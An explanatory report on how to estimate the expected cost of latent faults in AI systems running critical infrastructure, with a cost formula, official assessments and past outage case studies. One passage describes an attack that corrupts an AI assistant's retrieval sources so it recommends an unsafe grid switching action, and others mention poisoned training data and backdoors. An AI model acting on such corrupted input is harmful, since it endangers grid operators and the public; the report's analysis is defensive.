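# Estimating the expected cost of latent failures in AI systems used in critical infrastructure

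## Latent failures and the use of AI in critical infrastructure

A latent failure comes from a fault that sits undiscovered in a working system until some event triggers it. Safety researchers have studied such failures for decades in power stations, ships, spacecraft and hospitals. They now also matter for artificial intelligence (AI), because companies and public bodies use AI systems to help run electricity grids, transport, banks, communications and health services, where one failure can affect large numbers of people. Estimating the expected cost of these failures means asking what could go wrong, how likely each outcome is in a given year, and what each would cost.

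Suppose a hospital has a standby generator with a blocked fuel line. A technician runs the generator for five minutes every month, and it passes each time because the pipe already holds enough fuel for ten minutes. After six years of these tests, a storm cuts the mains supply, and the generator starts, runs for ten minutes and stops.

### Fault, trigger and failure

The blockage is a latent fault, an undiscovered defect or weakness in the system. The storm is the trigger, the event that turns the fault into a failure. The failure is the loss of power on the wards. If somebody had known about the blockage and cut the mains on purpose, it would also have been a vulnerability, which is a latent fault that an attacker can trigger.

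*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out much of the stricter vocabulary that computer engineers use. It defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state (including its computation, stored information and physical condition) that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. A fault is active while it causes an error and dormant otherwise. The paper emphasizes that many errors never reach the outside of the system, and so cause no failure. It also notes that a system can fail while meeting its specification, if the specification described its purpose badly. This is a greater concern with AI, because nobody can specify in advance what a model should do with every input it might receive.

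An operator may already know about a dormant fault and be waiting for a quiet weekend to install the repair. An undiscovered fault can also be active. For example, a forecasting model may underpredict demand by 2% every Sunday without anyone investigating, because reserve power stations cover the gap. For costing, that fault is still latent because nobody has identified it as something to fix.

### Active failures, latent failures and latent conditions

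James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, did much to popularise the term "latent". In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) distinguished between active and latent human failures that contribute to disasters. Active failures are errors and rule violations that have an immediate bad effect, usually committed by people at the controls, such as pilots, train drivers and control-room staff. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damage may lie dormant for a long time, until they combine with a local trigger and get past the system's defences. They mostly come from people far from the controls, such as designers, senior managers, regulators and maintenance staff. Reason's examples of triggers included the unusual cold on the night before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger and the electrical tests under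 way at Chernobyl when the reactor exploded.

Reason backed the distinction with figures from the nuclear industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. It attributed 52% to human performance, 33% to design and 7% to manufacturing, so at least 92% were man-made. Reason attributed only about 8% of the total to operators. That figure appears to be the share the institute classed as failure to follow procedures (16% of the 52%), and it would be higher if operators were also blamed for some of the gaps in knowledge or training. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, a history of Reason's models, also report his observation that the deeper an investigation goes, the more it focuses on latent factors. Despite these two caveats, the general finding that most causes were in place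 before the shift began probably still holds. The percentages describe reactors in the 1980s and should not be applied to AI.

Reason compared latent failures to pathogens in the body that cause disease only when combined with stress or a toxin. On this view, accidents become more likely as the number of pathogens in a system rises, and complex, opaque systems contain more of them. Nobody can foresee every trigger, but people with enough access and knowledge can look for the pathogens before an accident. Reason acknowledged that the idea was "far from being a workable theory" and would fail if investigators could recognise latent failures only in hindsight. Any estimate of expected cost depends on the same condition, because if hidden faults are discovered only through accidents, the estimator has little evidence except the record of earlier accidents.

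By the end of the decade Reason had changed his wording to "latent conditions". *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors, says that these may lie dormant for many years and that the decisions behind them "may be mistaken, but they need not be". Larouzee and Le Coze trace the change to John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, who had pointed out that a decision can create a latent condition without being an error. An analyst who searches only for errors can therefore miss latent conditions. For example, a utility that buys the most accurate demand forecast on the market has made no mistake, even if six of its neighbours buy the same one and all seven now have the same blind spot.

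The terms still cause confusion because Reason (1990) used "latent failure" for the weakness, which an engineer would call a fault. Cost estimates are clearer if "latent fault" means the weakness and "latent failure" means the event, because a fault can sit in a system for years and cost nothing until the event occurs.

### What counts as critical infrastructure

The European Union defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual assets or systems essential to vital functions of society, including health, safety, security and economic or social well-being (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026, *Resilience Meets Autonomy*). A 2022 EU directive names eleven critical sectors, compared with sixteen in the United States. The EU's sectors are energy, transport, banking, finance, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food.

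Lists like these help to decide whose losses an estimate should include, but they only partly match the EU's AI Act. The Act classes as "high-risk" any AI system that serves as a "safety component" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that a safety component is one whose failure may endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt operations. A bank's fraud filter belongs to a critical sector under the directive but is not on this list. An estimate limited to this list would therefore leave out most of finance.

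These sectors all have a low tolerance for interruption. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, lists the constraints under which operators work: continuous operation, old equipment connected to new, short windows for testing, and components whose inner workings the operator cannot inspect. Operators cannot shut down a grid for a month to test a new model, so faults that a longer trial would have exposed are more likely to go live.

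SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, including frontier models, data centres and specialised hardware. The group argues that the AI sector and other critical sectors already depend on each other, so one attack could cause a cascade, in which a failure leads to further failures in connected systems.

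### Three depths of integration

The harm a latent fault can do depends on how much authority the operator gives the AI system and how many other operators rely on the same system. We distinguish three depths of integration: advice to an operator, direct control, and one model or supplier shared by many operators.

At the level of advice, the system produces a forecast, a warning or a recommendation, and a person decides what to do with it. Demand forecasting at electricity utilities is the standard example, and HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, an opinion column, treats it as current practice. Sharma and Pursiainen describe drones and other robots that inspect transmission towers, pipelines and offshore wind farms and flag parts that need repair. They recommend requiring a person's approval before the system can proceed with decisions that have serious consequences,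 such as restoring service after an outage.

Requiring a person to approve an AI system's recommendations is a real defence, but a weaker one than the formal division of authority suggests. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a transmission operator uses a supplier's AI assistant to sort incidents and plan maintenance. The assistant has no formal authority over the grid. It draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout, and an attacker corrupts one of these sources. During a busy shift, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The engineer on duty, short of time and tired of alarms, accepts it because it looks like normal procedure.

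Under direct control, the system acts by itself. Sharma and Pursiainen give the examples of balancing load on a smart grid within milliseconds and stopping an electrical failure from spreading, where people are physically too slow to take part. They distinguish this from systems that run by themselves while a supervisor watches and can take over. A supervisor can stop a latent fault that develops over an hour, but not one that has done its damage within two seconds. In bank fraud control, a model may give advice by flagging a payment for a clerk or exercise control by blocking the payment.

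The depth of sharing is the number of operators that rely on one model or supplier, and it is separate from how much authority each of them grants. A tool that only gives advice is deeply integrated in this sense if forty utilities use it. Thapa and colleagues note that operators who look independent may share training data, model weights, software libraries, cloud hosting or update channels, and that a compromise of any of these can expose them all at once. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure. The closest precedent so far is cloud computing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recall warning in January 2024 about the concentration of everyday systems in a few cloud companies, and observe that several large outages have since demonstrated the risk.

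### How far adoption has gone

Careful attempts to measure how fast AI is being adopted in infrastructure have had difficulty, though much writing states confidently that adoption is fast. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji et al., 2024), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews what US federal agencies had published. The Department of Homeland Security had sorted more than 150 uses of AI across all sixteen sectors into ten categories. This official figure counts kinds of use, so one entry might represent a single trial or several hundred control rooms.

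Crichton and colleagues looked at further reports on finance, energy and water, and often could not tell whether a system was generative AI, which produces text or code, or an older model that predicts and classifies. It was also not always clear whether an operator was running the system, considering it, or only reading about a laboratory experiment. They found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology, the equipment that monitors and controls physical plant. Thousands of organisations work in those three sectors, and it was not known how many of them used AI or what they used it for.

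That was the position in October 2024, but in August 2026 Thapa and colleagues described frontier AI, meaning large general-purpose models and the agents that developers build on them, as increasingly present in the operational environments that support critical infrastructure. They also judged that operators were adopting generative and agentic tools faster than methods of checking them were maturing. Some of this use is not officially recorded because staff use unapproved tools to troubleshoot faults or write code, a practice known as shadow AI. Any count based on what organisations report will therefore be too low. For an estimate about one operator, an inventory of that operator's own systems, including shadow AI, is more useful than a sector-wide figure.

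### Why a fault in a learned model is different

A bug in ordinary code is a wrong instruction. If a scheduling program rejects 29 February as a date, it will do so on every machine that runs it, and an engineer can reproduce the problem, find the line and correct it.

A machine learning model has no such line for an engineer to find. Developers choose a structure with many adjustable values, called weights, and a training procedure alters the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Suppose a utility trains a demand forecast on ten winters in which the temperature never fell below −8°C. On a night of −17°C the model still returns a number, as it does for any input, but the number is 15% too low. The error arises because the weights were fitted to examples that included no night that cold, not because the program contains a bug in the usual sense. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that in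 genuinely new conditions AI systems may fail to act, fall back on brittle routines, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically.

Because a model's behaviour depends on the data, it can also go wrong without anyone changing it. If households in the region replace gas boilers with electric heat pumps, they will use more power on a cold evening than the old records suggest, and a model that forecast demand well last year will now have a latent fault. Attackers can exploit the same dependence. Sharma and Pursiainen describe poisoned training data and hidden backdoors, vulnerabilities that leave a model working normally until a chosen trigger appears.

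Avižienis and colleagues class every modification of a system in use as development, so an update to any software can introduce new faults, just as the original development could. With ordinary code, a careful engineer can often confine a change to one part of the program, but retraining may shift all of a model's weights at once. A new version that handles cold nights well may do worse on public holidays, and only a test that covers public holidays would reveal it. Where a supplier hosts the model and controls the updates, the operator may not even know that there is a new version to test.

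Large conventional programs, like AI systems, fail through interactions that no single line of code explains. Much of an AI system in a control room is also ordinary code that collects data, calls the model and passes on the result. Evidence from past software failures should apply fairly well to that code, though it is much less certain to apply to the learned part.

### The argument that adoption will be costly to reverse

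These risks would worry operators less if they could remove a bad system cheaply, but Pendleton and colleagues argue in their December 2026 paper that the opportunity to do so is closing. They write that AI is becoming integral to the core functions of American infrastructure, while the ability to guard against the risks lags behind. AI in turn depends on power, water, data centres and telecommunications. They also expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer occasions for a person to step in. They therefore argue for safeguards now, before models and infrastructure become so interdependent that changing course is "difficult and prohibitively costly".

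Their main precedent is the internet. Utilities began to connect their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Crichton and colleagues had drawn on the same history two years earlier and found it somewhat reassuring, because operators could reuse the lessons of cybersecurity. The precedent shows that adding protection afterwards is slow. It is weaker evidence that AI will be as hard to remove, because an operator can probably replace a forecasting tool more easily than a communications network, at least while someone on the staff still knows how to make the forecast without it.

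Pendleton and colleagues also contrast a bank, where a failed model might produce an unneeded fraud alert, with a utility, where customers might lose power or water. This seems to understate the risk at banks. A fraud model that wrongly blocks payments at one bank for an hour is a nuisance, but the same failure at thirty banks on the last Friday of the month could leave many people unable to buy food or fuel.

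## Setting up the calculation

Other people can judge an estimate of the cost of latent faults more easily if its author makes and records four choices before entering any number: whose losses to count, what to include in the system, how long a period to cover, and what to compare the system with. Two analysts who agree on every fact about a bank's fraud model could still reach very different estimates if they make these choices differently. One might count only the bank's losses, while the other adds those of customers whose payments the model blocks. They could also disagree about whether the data feed is part of the system.

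### Where the system ends

For a demand forecast at an electricity utility, the narrowest system boundary includes only the trained model. A wider one also includes the weather feed, the code that passes data to the model, the control room screen and the engineer who reads it. A temperature sensor stuck at 4°C counts as a latent fault of the system only under the wider boundary, though customers lose the same power whichever boundary is used.

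*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues for the wide boundary because, as systems become more autonomous, an assessment has to extend beyond the model and its data to the system's stored state, its permissions, its actions and the way people work with it. The paper adapts failure mode and effects analysis, an older method in which engineers list each way a part can fail and what would follow. The adapted version covers components, the operating loop, the conduct of AI agents, and effects on networks and governance. Such a list is a practical start for a cost estimate because each line is a possible fault to price.

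Supply contracts may belong on the list too, because a usage quota too small for a stormy night is a latent fault even if the model works perfectly. Suppliers of hosted models often charge by the token, a short piece of text, and cap how many a customer can use. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that the cyber agencies of five countries warned in October 2026 that heavy use could exhaust these quotas and disrupt critical services. The agencies advised infrastructure operators to keep manual fallbacks ready.

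Wherever the analyst draws the system's boundary, each safeguard should count only once. If the analyst has already lowered the system's estimated failure rate to account for the engineer's checks, those checks cannot also count as the fallback (the people, procedures or simpler equipment that take over when the system fails).

### Whose costs count, and over what period

The utility's cost from a failure is what it loses itself, such as unsold power, overtime, compensation and fines. The cost to society covers everyone's losses, including those the utility may never pay for, such as spoiled stock at a supermarket. It leaves out fines, because they only move money from the utility to the government. A regulator needs the cost to society and a utility buying insurance needs its own cost, so a good estimate often gives both.

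The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes a related split in US federal policy between asset-centred and function-centred approaches to risk. Roughly, an asset-centred approach starts from a facility, such as a pumping station, and a function-centred approach starts from a service, such as drinking water. An analyst who starts from the facility can easily count its owner's losses and forget the people who depend on the service.

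A year is a convenient period because budgets and insurance premiums run by the year, but it does not suit every fault. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) cites a definition of software reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. It suggests that for AI, counting cycles of use may work better than counting calendar time. A utility that runs its forecast every hour makes 8,760 forecasts a year, so a fault that spoils one forecast in 876,000 will appear about once a century. If the utility starts to run the forecast every five minutes, the same fault will appear about once in eight years. But a fault triggered only by a night of −17°C will stay as rare as before, because its frequency depends on the weather.

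The "specified environment" also matters. A failure rate from mild coastal winters is of little use for estimating the rate in inland winters, and retraining the model can make any earlier rate out of date.

### Compared with what

The most important choice is what to compare the AI system with. It usually takes over work from people or older software, and they failed too. The useful figure is therefore the expected cost of failures with the AI system minus the expected cost without it.

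The right comparison for an AI system is often an older program. The US Government Accountability Office's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) reports that federal agencies said their sectors had adopted AI mainly for functions that were already partly automated. An analyst who compares a new forecasting model with an engineer working from a paper chart may credit the model with improvements that came from earlier software.

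The calculation also depends on whether the AI system replaces the existing check or is added to it. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an example in which a person detects 80% of hazards and an AI tool detects 60%. If both check everything and their errors are independent, 8% of hazards get past both (40% of 20%), compared with 20% for the person alone. So adding a tool that is worse than the person can still reduce the number of missed hazards.

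That gain depends on the person looking as hard as before. Suppose they relax when using the tool and notice only 50% of hazards. The pair then misses 20%, which is no better than the person working alone. If the employer dismisses the person and keeps the tool, the share missed doubles to 40%. The paper limits its claim to cases where human and AI errors are only weakly correlated. This condition is demanding because a hazard that is hard for a person to see may be hard for the tool as well.

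### The formula

Once the choices are made, the calculation multiplies three quantities for each fault and adds up the results:

Yearly expected cost = rate at which faults are triggered × share of failures that the fallback does not catch × cost of an uncaught failure, summed over faults

In symbols:

E = Σ (r × m × C)

Here E is the expected cost per year, r is the number of triggers per year, m is the fraction of failures that the fallback misses, C is the cost of each uncaught failure, and Σ means the sum over all faults.

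Analysts can't list undiscovered faults individually, so in practice they sum over the kinds of fault that the system might have. For each kind, the rate r is the probability that the fault exists multiplied by how often its trigger occurs. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a forecasting system has a fault that makes its forecasts badly wrong below −15°C, and nights that cold come once in 20 years. Then r is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 a year, or once in 100 years. Analysts estimate these rates from operating records, tests and expert judgement.

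m has to describe how the fallback performs under the conditions of the trigger, not on an average day. The cold night that throws off the forecast may also stop reserve power stations from starting. The standby generator with the blocked fuel line passed every monthly test but failed during the storm, so an analyst who estimated m from the test record would have set it at zero.

This form of the formula assigns no cost to caught failures, though they usually cost something. If staff have to work through the night or buy expensive reserve power each time they catch one, the analyst can add a second term for each fault, r × (1 − m) × the cost of a caught failure.

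### A base case

The figures in this example are invented. A utility gives its engineers an AI forecast as advice. An event triggers a latent fault once in 100 years, the engineers catch nine failures in ten, and each uncaught failure costs society $16 million.

0.01 × 0.1 × $16,000,000 = $16,000 a year

An uncaught failure happens once in 1,000 years on average and costs the utility's customers $16 million, so no actual year will cost them $16,000. The yearly figure is useful for comparing systems and for adding up the costs of many systems, but it doesn't show how large the loss would be in a year with a failure. It can also be badly wrong if one input is wrong. If the engineers turn out to catch nothing, the expected cost rises from $16,000 to $160,000 a year.

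The utility still has to subtract the cost of the program it used before. Suppose that program failed once in 40 years, with the same fallback and the same cost per failure. It would have cost $40,000 a year, so the AI forecast saves $24,000 a year. But the engineers may have worked with the old program for so long that they caught 99 in 100 of its mistakes. In that case it cost only $4,000 a year, and the AI forecast adds $12,000 a year even though it fails less than half as often.

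### Which term each depth of integration changes

When an AI system gives advice, the person who reads it is the main fallback, so the depth of integration mostly affects m. The share missed is low while engineers check each recommendation against their own judgement, and rises as they begin to approve them out of habit.

Direct control also affects m, usually more strongly. When damage happens too fast for a supervisor to stop it, m is close to 1 unless automatic equipment, such as a relay that disconnects an overloaded line, can intervene.

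Suppose forty utilities each have the base-case forecast. Their combined expected cost is 40 × $16,000 = $640,000 a year. If all forty use one model and the same event triggers the fault in all of them, the losses fall in fewer, larger events, but the expected cost stays the same as long as each fallback still catches nine in ten failures and each uncaught failure still costs $16 million. The expected cost rises when failing together makes each failure worse. A utility that would normally buy power from its neighbours cannot do so if they are short too, which raises m, and a longer outage over a wider area raises C. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) notes that common-cause failures and cascades make reliability analysis much more complex, and this dependence between the terms is a large part of the reason.

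With more invented figures, the effect on one utility might look like this:

| Depth of integration | r (per year) | m | C | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice (base case) | 0.01 | 0.1 | $16 million | $16,000 |
| Direct control | 0.01 | 0.5 | $16 million | $80,000 |
| Advice from a model shared with neighbours | 0.01 | 0.2 | $24 million | $48,000 |

### How official assessments fell short

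The United States has tried to assess these risks for every critical sector. An executive order of October 2023 required the nine federal agencies responsible for these sectors to report on the risks of AI within 90 days. The agencies produced 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for elections. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed them in December 2024 against six criteria drawn from federal guidance. Under these criteria, an assessment should document its method, identify the uses of AI in the sector, identify the potential risks, evaluate the level of each risk, identify ways to reduce the risks, and match those measures to the risks.

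The agencies described their uses of AI and protective measures well but rarely estimated probabilities. All 17 assessments identified uses of AI, 15 fully documented their method, and 16 identified protective measures, such as backup systems and switches to shut down a compromised model. Only one identified how likely its risks were. None measured both the size of the harm and its probability, so an expected cost cannot be calculated from any of them. Ten made no attempt to match protective measures to risks, and seven did so only in part. GAO attributed this partly to the missing risk levels. Without risk levels, an agency cannot tell whether a backup system is worth its price.

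Even an assessment that met all six criteria might not supply the numbers for the formula. GAO defines likelihood as the probability that a threat "is capable of exploiting a given vulnerability", which is different from how often it will do so. Its definition of impact covers the unauthorised disclosure, alteration or destruction of information, and the loss of information or of access to a system. These definitions suit a cyberattack but fit an accidental latent failure poorly, because a system that is running normally on intact data can still produce a forecast that is 15% too low on a freezing night.

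The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short and that data on the uses and risks of AI were scarce. The lack of data is a serious problem because an agency cannot count failures that nobody has recorded, but it could still have given a wide range and explained its reasons. Most agencies had also followed a template in which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not ask for likelihood or level of risk. DHS issued a new template in August 2024 and invited agencies to give percentages or rankings, but GAO found that the template still did not fully cover likelihood or level of risk. Another DHS framework that November covered impact but not likelihood. DHS accepted the recommendation to fix the guidance and promised to do so by 31 March 2025.

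It had not done so by July 2026, when GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with a new estimated completion date of 31 March 2027. DHS explained that a March 2025 executive order had led to a review of national infrastructure policy, and that work on sector risk assessments could not proceed until the review ended.

The same White House order called for a National Risk Register that "identifies, articulates, and quantifies" risks to infrastructure within 240 days, by mid-November 2025. Such a register could supply some of the missing probabilities. But MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports that in October 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of DHS that coordinates this work, still planned to help the White House develop it. The order limits the register to "natural and malign" risks, and it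 is unclear whether either category covers an unintended design fault. The agency's new strategy also gives lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", the kind of assessment most likely to include accidental faults.

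## What past latent failures cost

Past failures are the best first source of numbers for the formula, because investigators and companies have reconstructed some of them almost minute by minute. The six cases here are a blackout, a trading loss, three outages at technology companies and a fleet of stalled robotaxis. Only the Cloudflare outage and the stalled Waymo robotaxis involved AI. The main sources give a cost in money for only three of the six cases.

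### A silent alarm and a forgotten trading function

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. It began in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy monitored its part of the grid with a computer system called XA/21. The system's alarm program was supposed to alert operators when a line shut down or neared its limits. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) explains that the software had a race condition, a bug that let two processes write to the same data at the same moment. This could happen only within a window of milliseconds. When it finally did, it corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

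FirstEnergy had run the XA/21 since 1995 and had last given it a major update in 1998, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), so the fault had probably been there for five to eight years. The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The system had no alarm to tell the operators that the alarms had stopped. At 14:41 the main server failed, and the backup took over the stalled alarm program and failed 13 minutes later. Technical staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw that everything appeared to be running, but the alarms were still frozen, and the staff did not check with the control room that they had come back. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, while the operators discounted phone calls from people who could see that something was wrong. Soon after 16:00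 the failure spread across the north-east.

The task force cites an estimate from ELCON, an association of large electricity users, that puts the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. For Canada, it reports that gross domestic product fell by 0.7% in August and that Ontario's manufacturing shipments fell by C$2.3 billion. Because the Canadian figures measure lost output and shipments, an analyst can't simply add them to the American cost range.

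Entering $4–10 billion as the cost of a race condition would also be a mistake, because the C in the formula is the average cost over all uncaught alarm failures, including those on days when no line touches a tree. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before, in other ways, without causing a blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the industry's reliability body, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames decisions and failures to act by people and organisations. FirstEnergy had let the trees grow, and after losing a power station at 13:31 it did not check whether the grid could survive another loss.

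The cost is easier to assign at Knight Capital, an American trading firm. Its order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges, contained an old function called Power Peg. According to the finance professor Varma in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but did not delete or deactivate its code. In 2005 Knight moved a section of the router's code earlier in the sequence. Finance Magnates reports that this made the function defective. Nobody noticed the defect for seven years because the function was not in use.

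In late July 2012, Knight Capital made a mistake while installing new code in its router for an upcoming New York Stock Exchange programme. On 1 August, orders eligible for the programme triggered an old function that could not detect when an order had been filled and so kept sending more. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes when it had only 212 to fill. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

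Knight had safeguards that might have limited the damage. An internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router, but they did not prevent the loss. Knight had also set capital thresholds, but the law firm Seward & Kissel notes that Knight had never linked its trading accounts to them, so it kept sending orders after passing its own limits.

The $460 million is a good measure of the cost to Knight but not to society, because much of what Knight lost on bad trades presumably went to the traders on the other side. A regulator would be more concerned about the disturbance to the market and the near-collapse of a firm that other investors relied on.

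### Faults in software that many organisations share

Knight's fault mainly harmed Knight, but when many organisations depend on one supplier, a similar mistake can stop all of them at once. This happened in July 2024 with the security company CrowdStrike, whose software runs in the core of the Windows operating system and looks for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a February 2024 release that introduced a new type of detection rule with 21 fields, although the code that fed the rules supplied only 20 values.

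The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything, because the software then never read the missing value. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases had a wildcard there, so they passed without using the missing part, as the monthly test of the hospital generator had. The updates it sent out between 8 and 24 April "performed as expected in production", according to its later guidance for customers. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value in the 21st field, and the software read past the end of its list and crashed the computer.

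CrowdStrike checked the update before release, but the checking program was also written as if the software would receive 21 values, so it approved the rule. The company then sent out the update without first testing it on a small group of machines. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines running its software were back online.

Delta Air Lines estimated its own loss at $500 million, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages* (2024). The figure is weak evidence for the total loss because it covers only one customer, and Delta was seeking damages and had a reason to estimate generously. If the figure is right, the total must be higher.

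CrowdStrike's software includes machine-learning models, but the company says the faulty update was separate from them. In November 2025, a similar problem affected a machine-learning system at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing its "features", the traits of a request that it uses, and Cloudflare sends a fresh copy to its whole network every few minutes. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its software had reserved memory for at most 200 features, which seemed ample because the model used about 60.

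At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the feature file had always relied on only one set of tables being visible. After the change, a second set was visible too, and the query listed many features more than once. The file grew from 60 features to more than 200, and the program that read it stopped with an error instead of keeping the previous version. The number of features must therefore have more than tripled, although Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled.

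Customers began to see errors at 11:28. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services, found that a significant share of the Cloudflare-dependent services it tracked were failing within minutes. Cloudflare's engineers took longer to understand why, because the network kept recovering and failing again. They had updated only part of the database, so each new file could be good or bad. They suspected an attack, especially after Cloudflare's status page went down by coincidence. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services were working by 17:06. Cloudflare called it its worst outage since 2019. The headline of LexisNexis' *Cloudflare Outage*, a news item about a post by Cloudflare's chief technology officer, attributes the disruption to a "latent bug", though Cloudflare's own report doesn't use the word "latent".

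Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no errors, but the bot detector gave every request a score of zero. Any customer with a rule to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors. This failure may be the more useful precedent for an estimate about AI, because a crash shows up within minutes, while a model that keeps returning numbers can be wrong for much longer before anyone checks.

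Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an outage a month earlier that did not involve a model, but AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* is unusually clear about how a failure outlasts its cause. The fault was another race condition, which AWS calls latent, in the system that updates the internet address of DynamoDB, a widely used database service. One program writes plans that list the current servers. Three others put the plans into effect, and AWS runs them separately so that one can fail without the rest.

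On 19 October 2025, one of the three programs was unusually slow. It checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it acted, a second program installed a much newer plan. The slow program then overwrote that plan with its old one. The second program, which was by then clearing out old plans, deleted the one that had just gone into use. This left DynamoDB with no address, and engineers had to repair the record by hand because the automation could not.

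Engineers restored DynamoDB's address in less than three hours. The wider disruption lasted nearly twelve hours more because other AWS services that depended on DynamoDB could not resume immediately. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that its attempts expired before they could finish, and AWS had no established procedure for this. After engineers cleared that problem, new servers started without working connections because of a backlog of network settings. Automatic health checks then marked working equipment as faulty and took it out of service.

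ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected services. Correcting the original fault took less than a fifth of the outage's length, so a cost estimate based only on that time would have left out most of the outage. Neither AWS nor Cloudflare gave a cost for its outage or said how long its fault had been present.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

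A backlog also stopped many of Waymo's driverless taxis two months later. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, at one point affecting 130,000 customers (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that requests piled up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

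A queue like this can grow quickly even if the remote team is only slightly too small. Suppose, with invented figures, that the team can answer 50 requests a minute and receives 70. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 12 minutes. Stopped cars also make traffic worse for the others. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, and a remote-assistance system that treats each car as independent may struggle to clear such a jam.

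Waymo had adopted the confirmation rule out of caution during its early deployment, and the rule had worked in smaller outages. In Reason's later terms, it was a latent condition, a sensible decision that became a weakness as the fleet grew. The company said afterwards that it was adjusting the rule to its current scale and giving the cars information about power cuts, so they could cross junctions without working traffic lights more decisively.

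The power cut also overwhelmed the next fallback, Waymo's telephone hotline for police and firefighters. Waymo told a hearing that the surge in requests delayed answers on the hotline, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* also reports the 53-minute wait.

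Nobody has published a total cost. Local News Matters reports over 1,500 disabled cars, stopped trains and a stuck ambulance, but says the cost of the help that police and firefighters have given Waymo is hard to capture. San Francisco told the state regulator that driverless cars had directly affected the fire department's response in three events, and that the city's own records could not give a full picture. Waymo had more of the data, but it gave no count of the stalled cars in its public remarks to the regulator on 9 January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). An estimate for this case would have to start from the delays to traffic and emergency services and put a price on each.

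### The six cases compared

| Case | Latent fault | Time hidden | Trigger | Why the fallback failed | Spread | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout, August 2003 | Race condition in alarm software | Probably 5–8 years | Rare timing of alarm events | Backup server took over the stalled program | 50 million people | $4–10 billion in the US, from ELCON via the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force |
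| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Defective code left in a router | 7 years | Mistake in installing new code | Accounts not linked to capital limits | Mainly one firm | More than $460 million, per the SEC |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 21 fields defined, 20 values supplied | 5 months | First rule to use the 21st field | Checking program wrongly assumed 21 values | Windows computers at many organisations | $500 million at Delta alone, its own estimate, via Vumetric |
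| AWS, October 2025 | Race condition in address updates | Not stated | One unusually slow program | Automation could not repair the empty record | Slack, Snapchat and many others, for over 14 hours | None from AWS |
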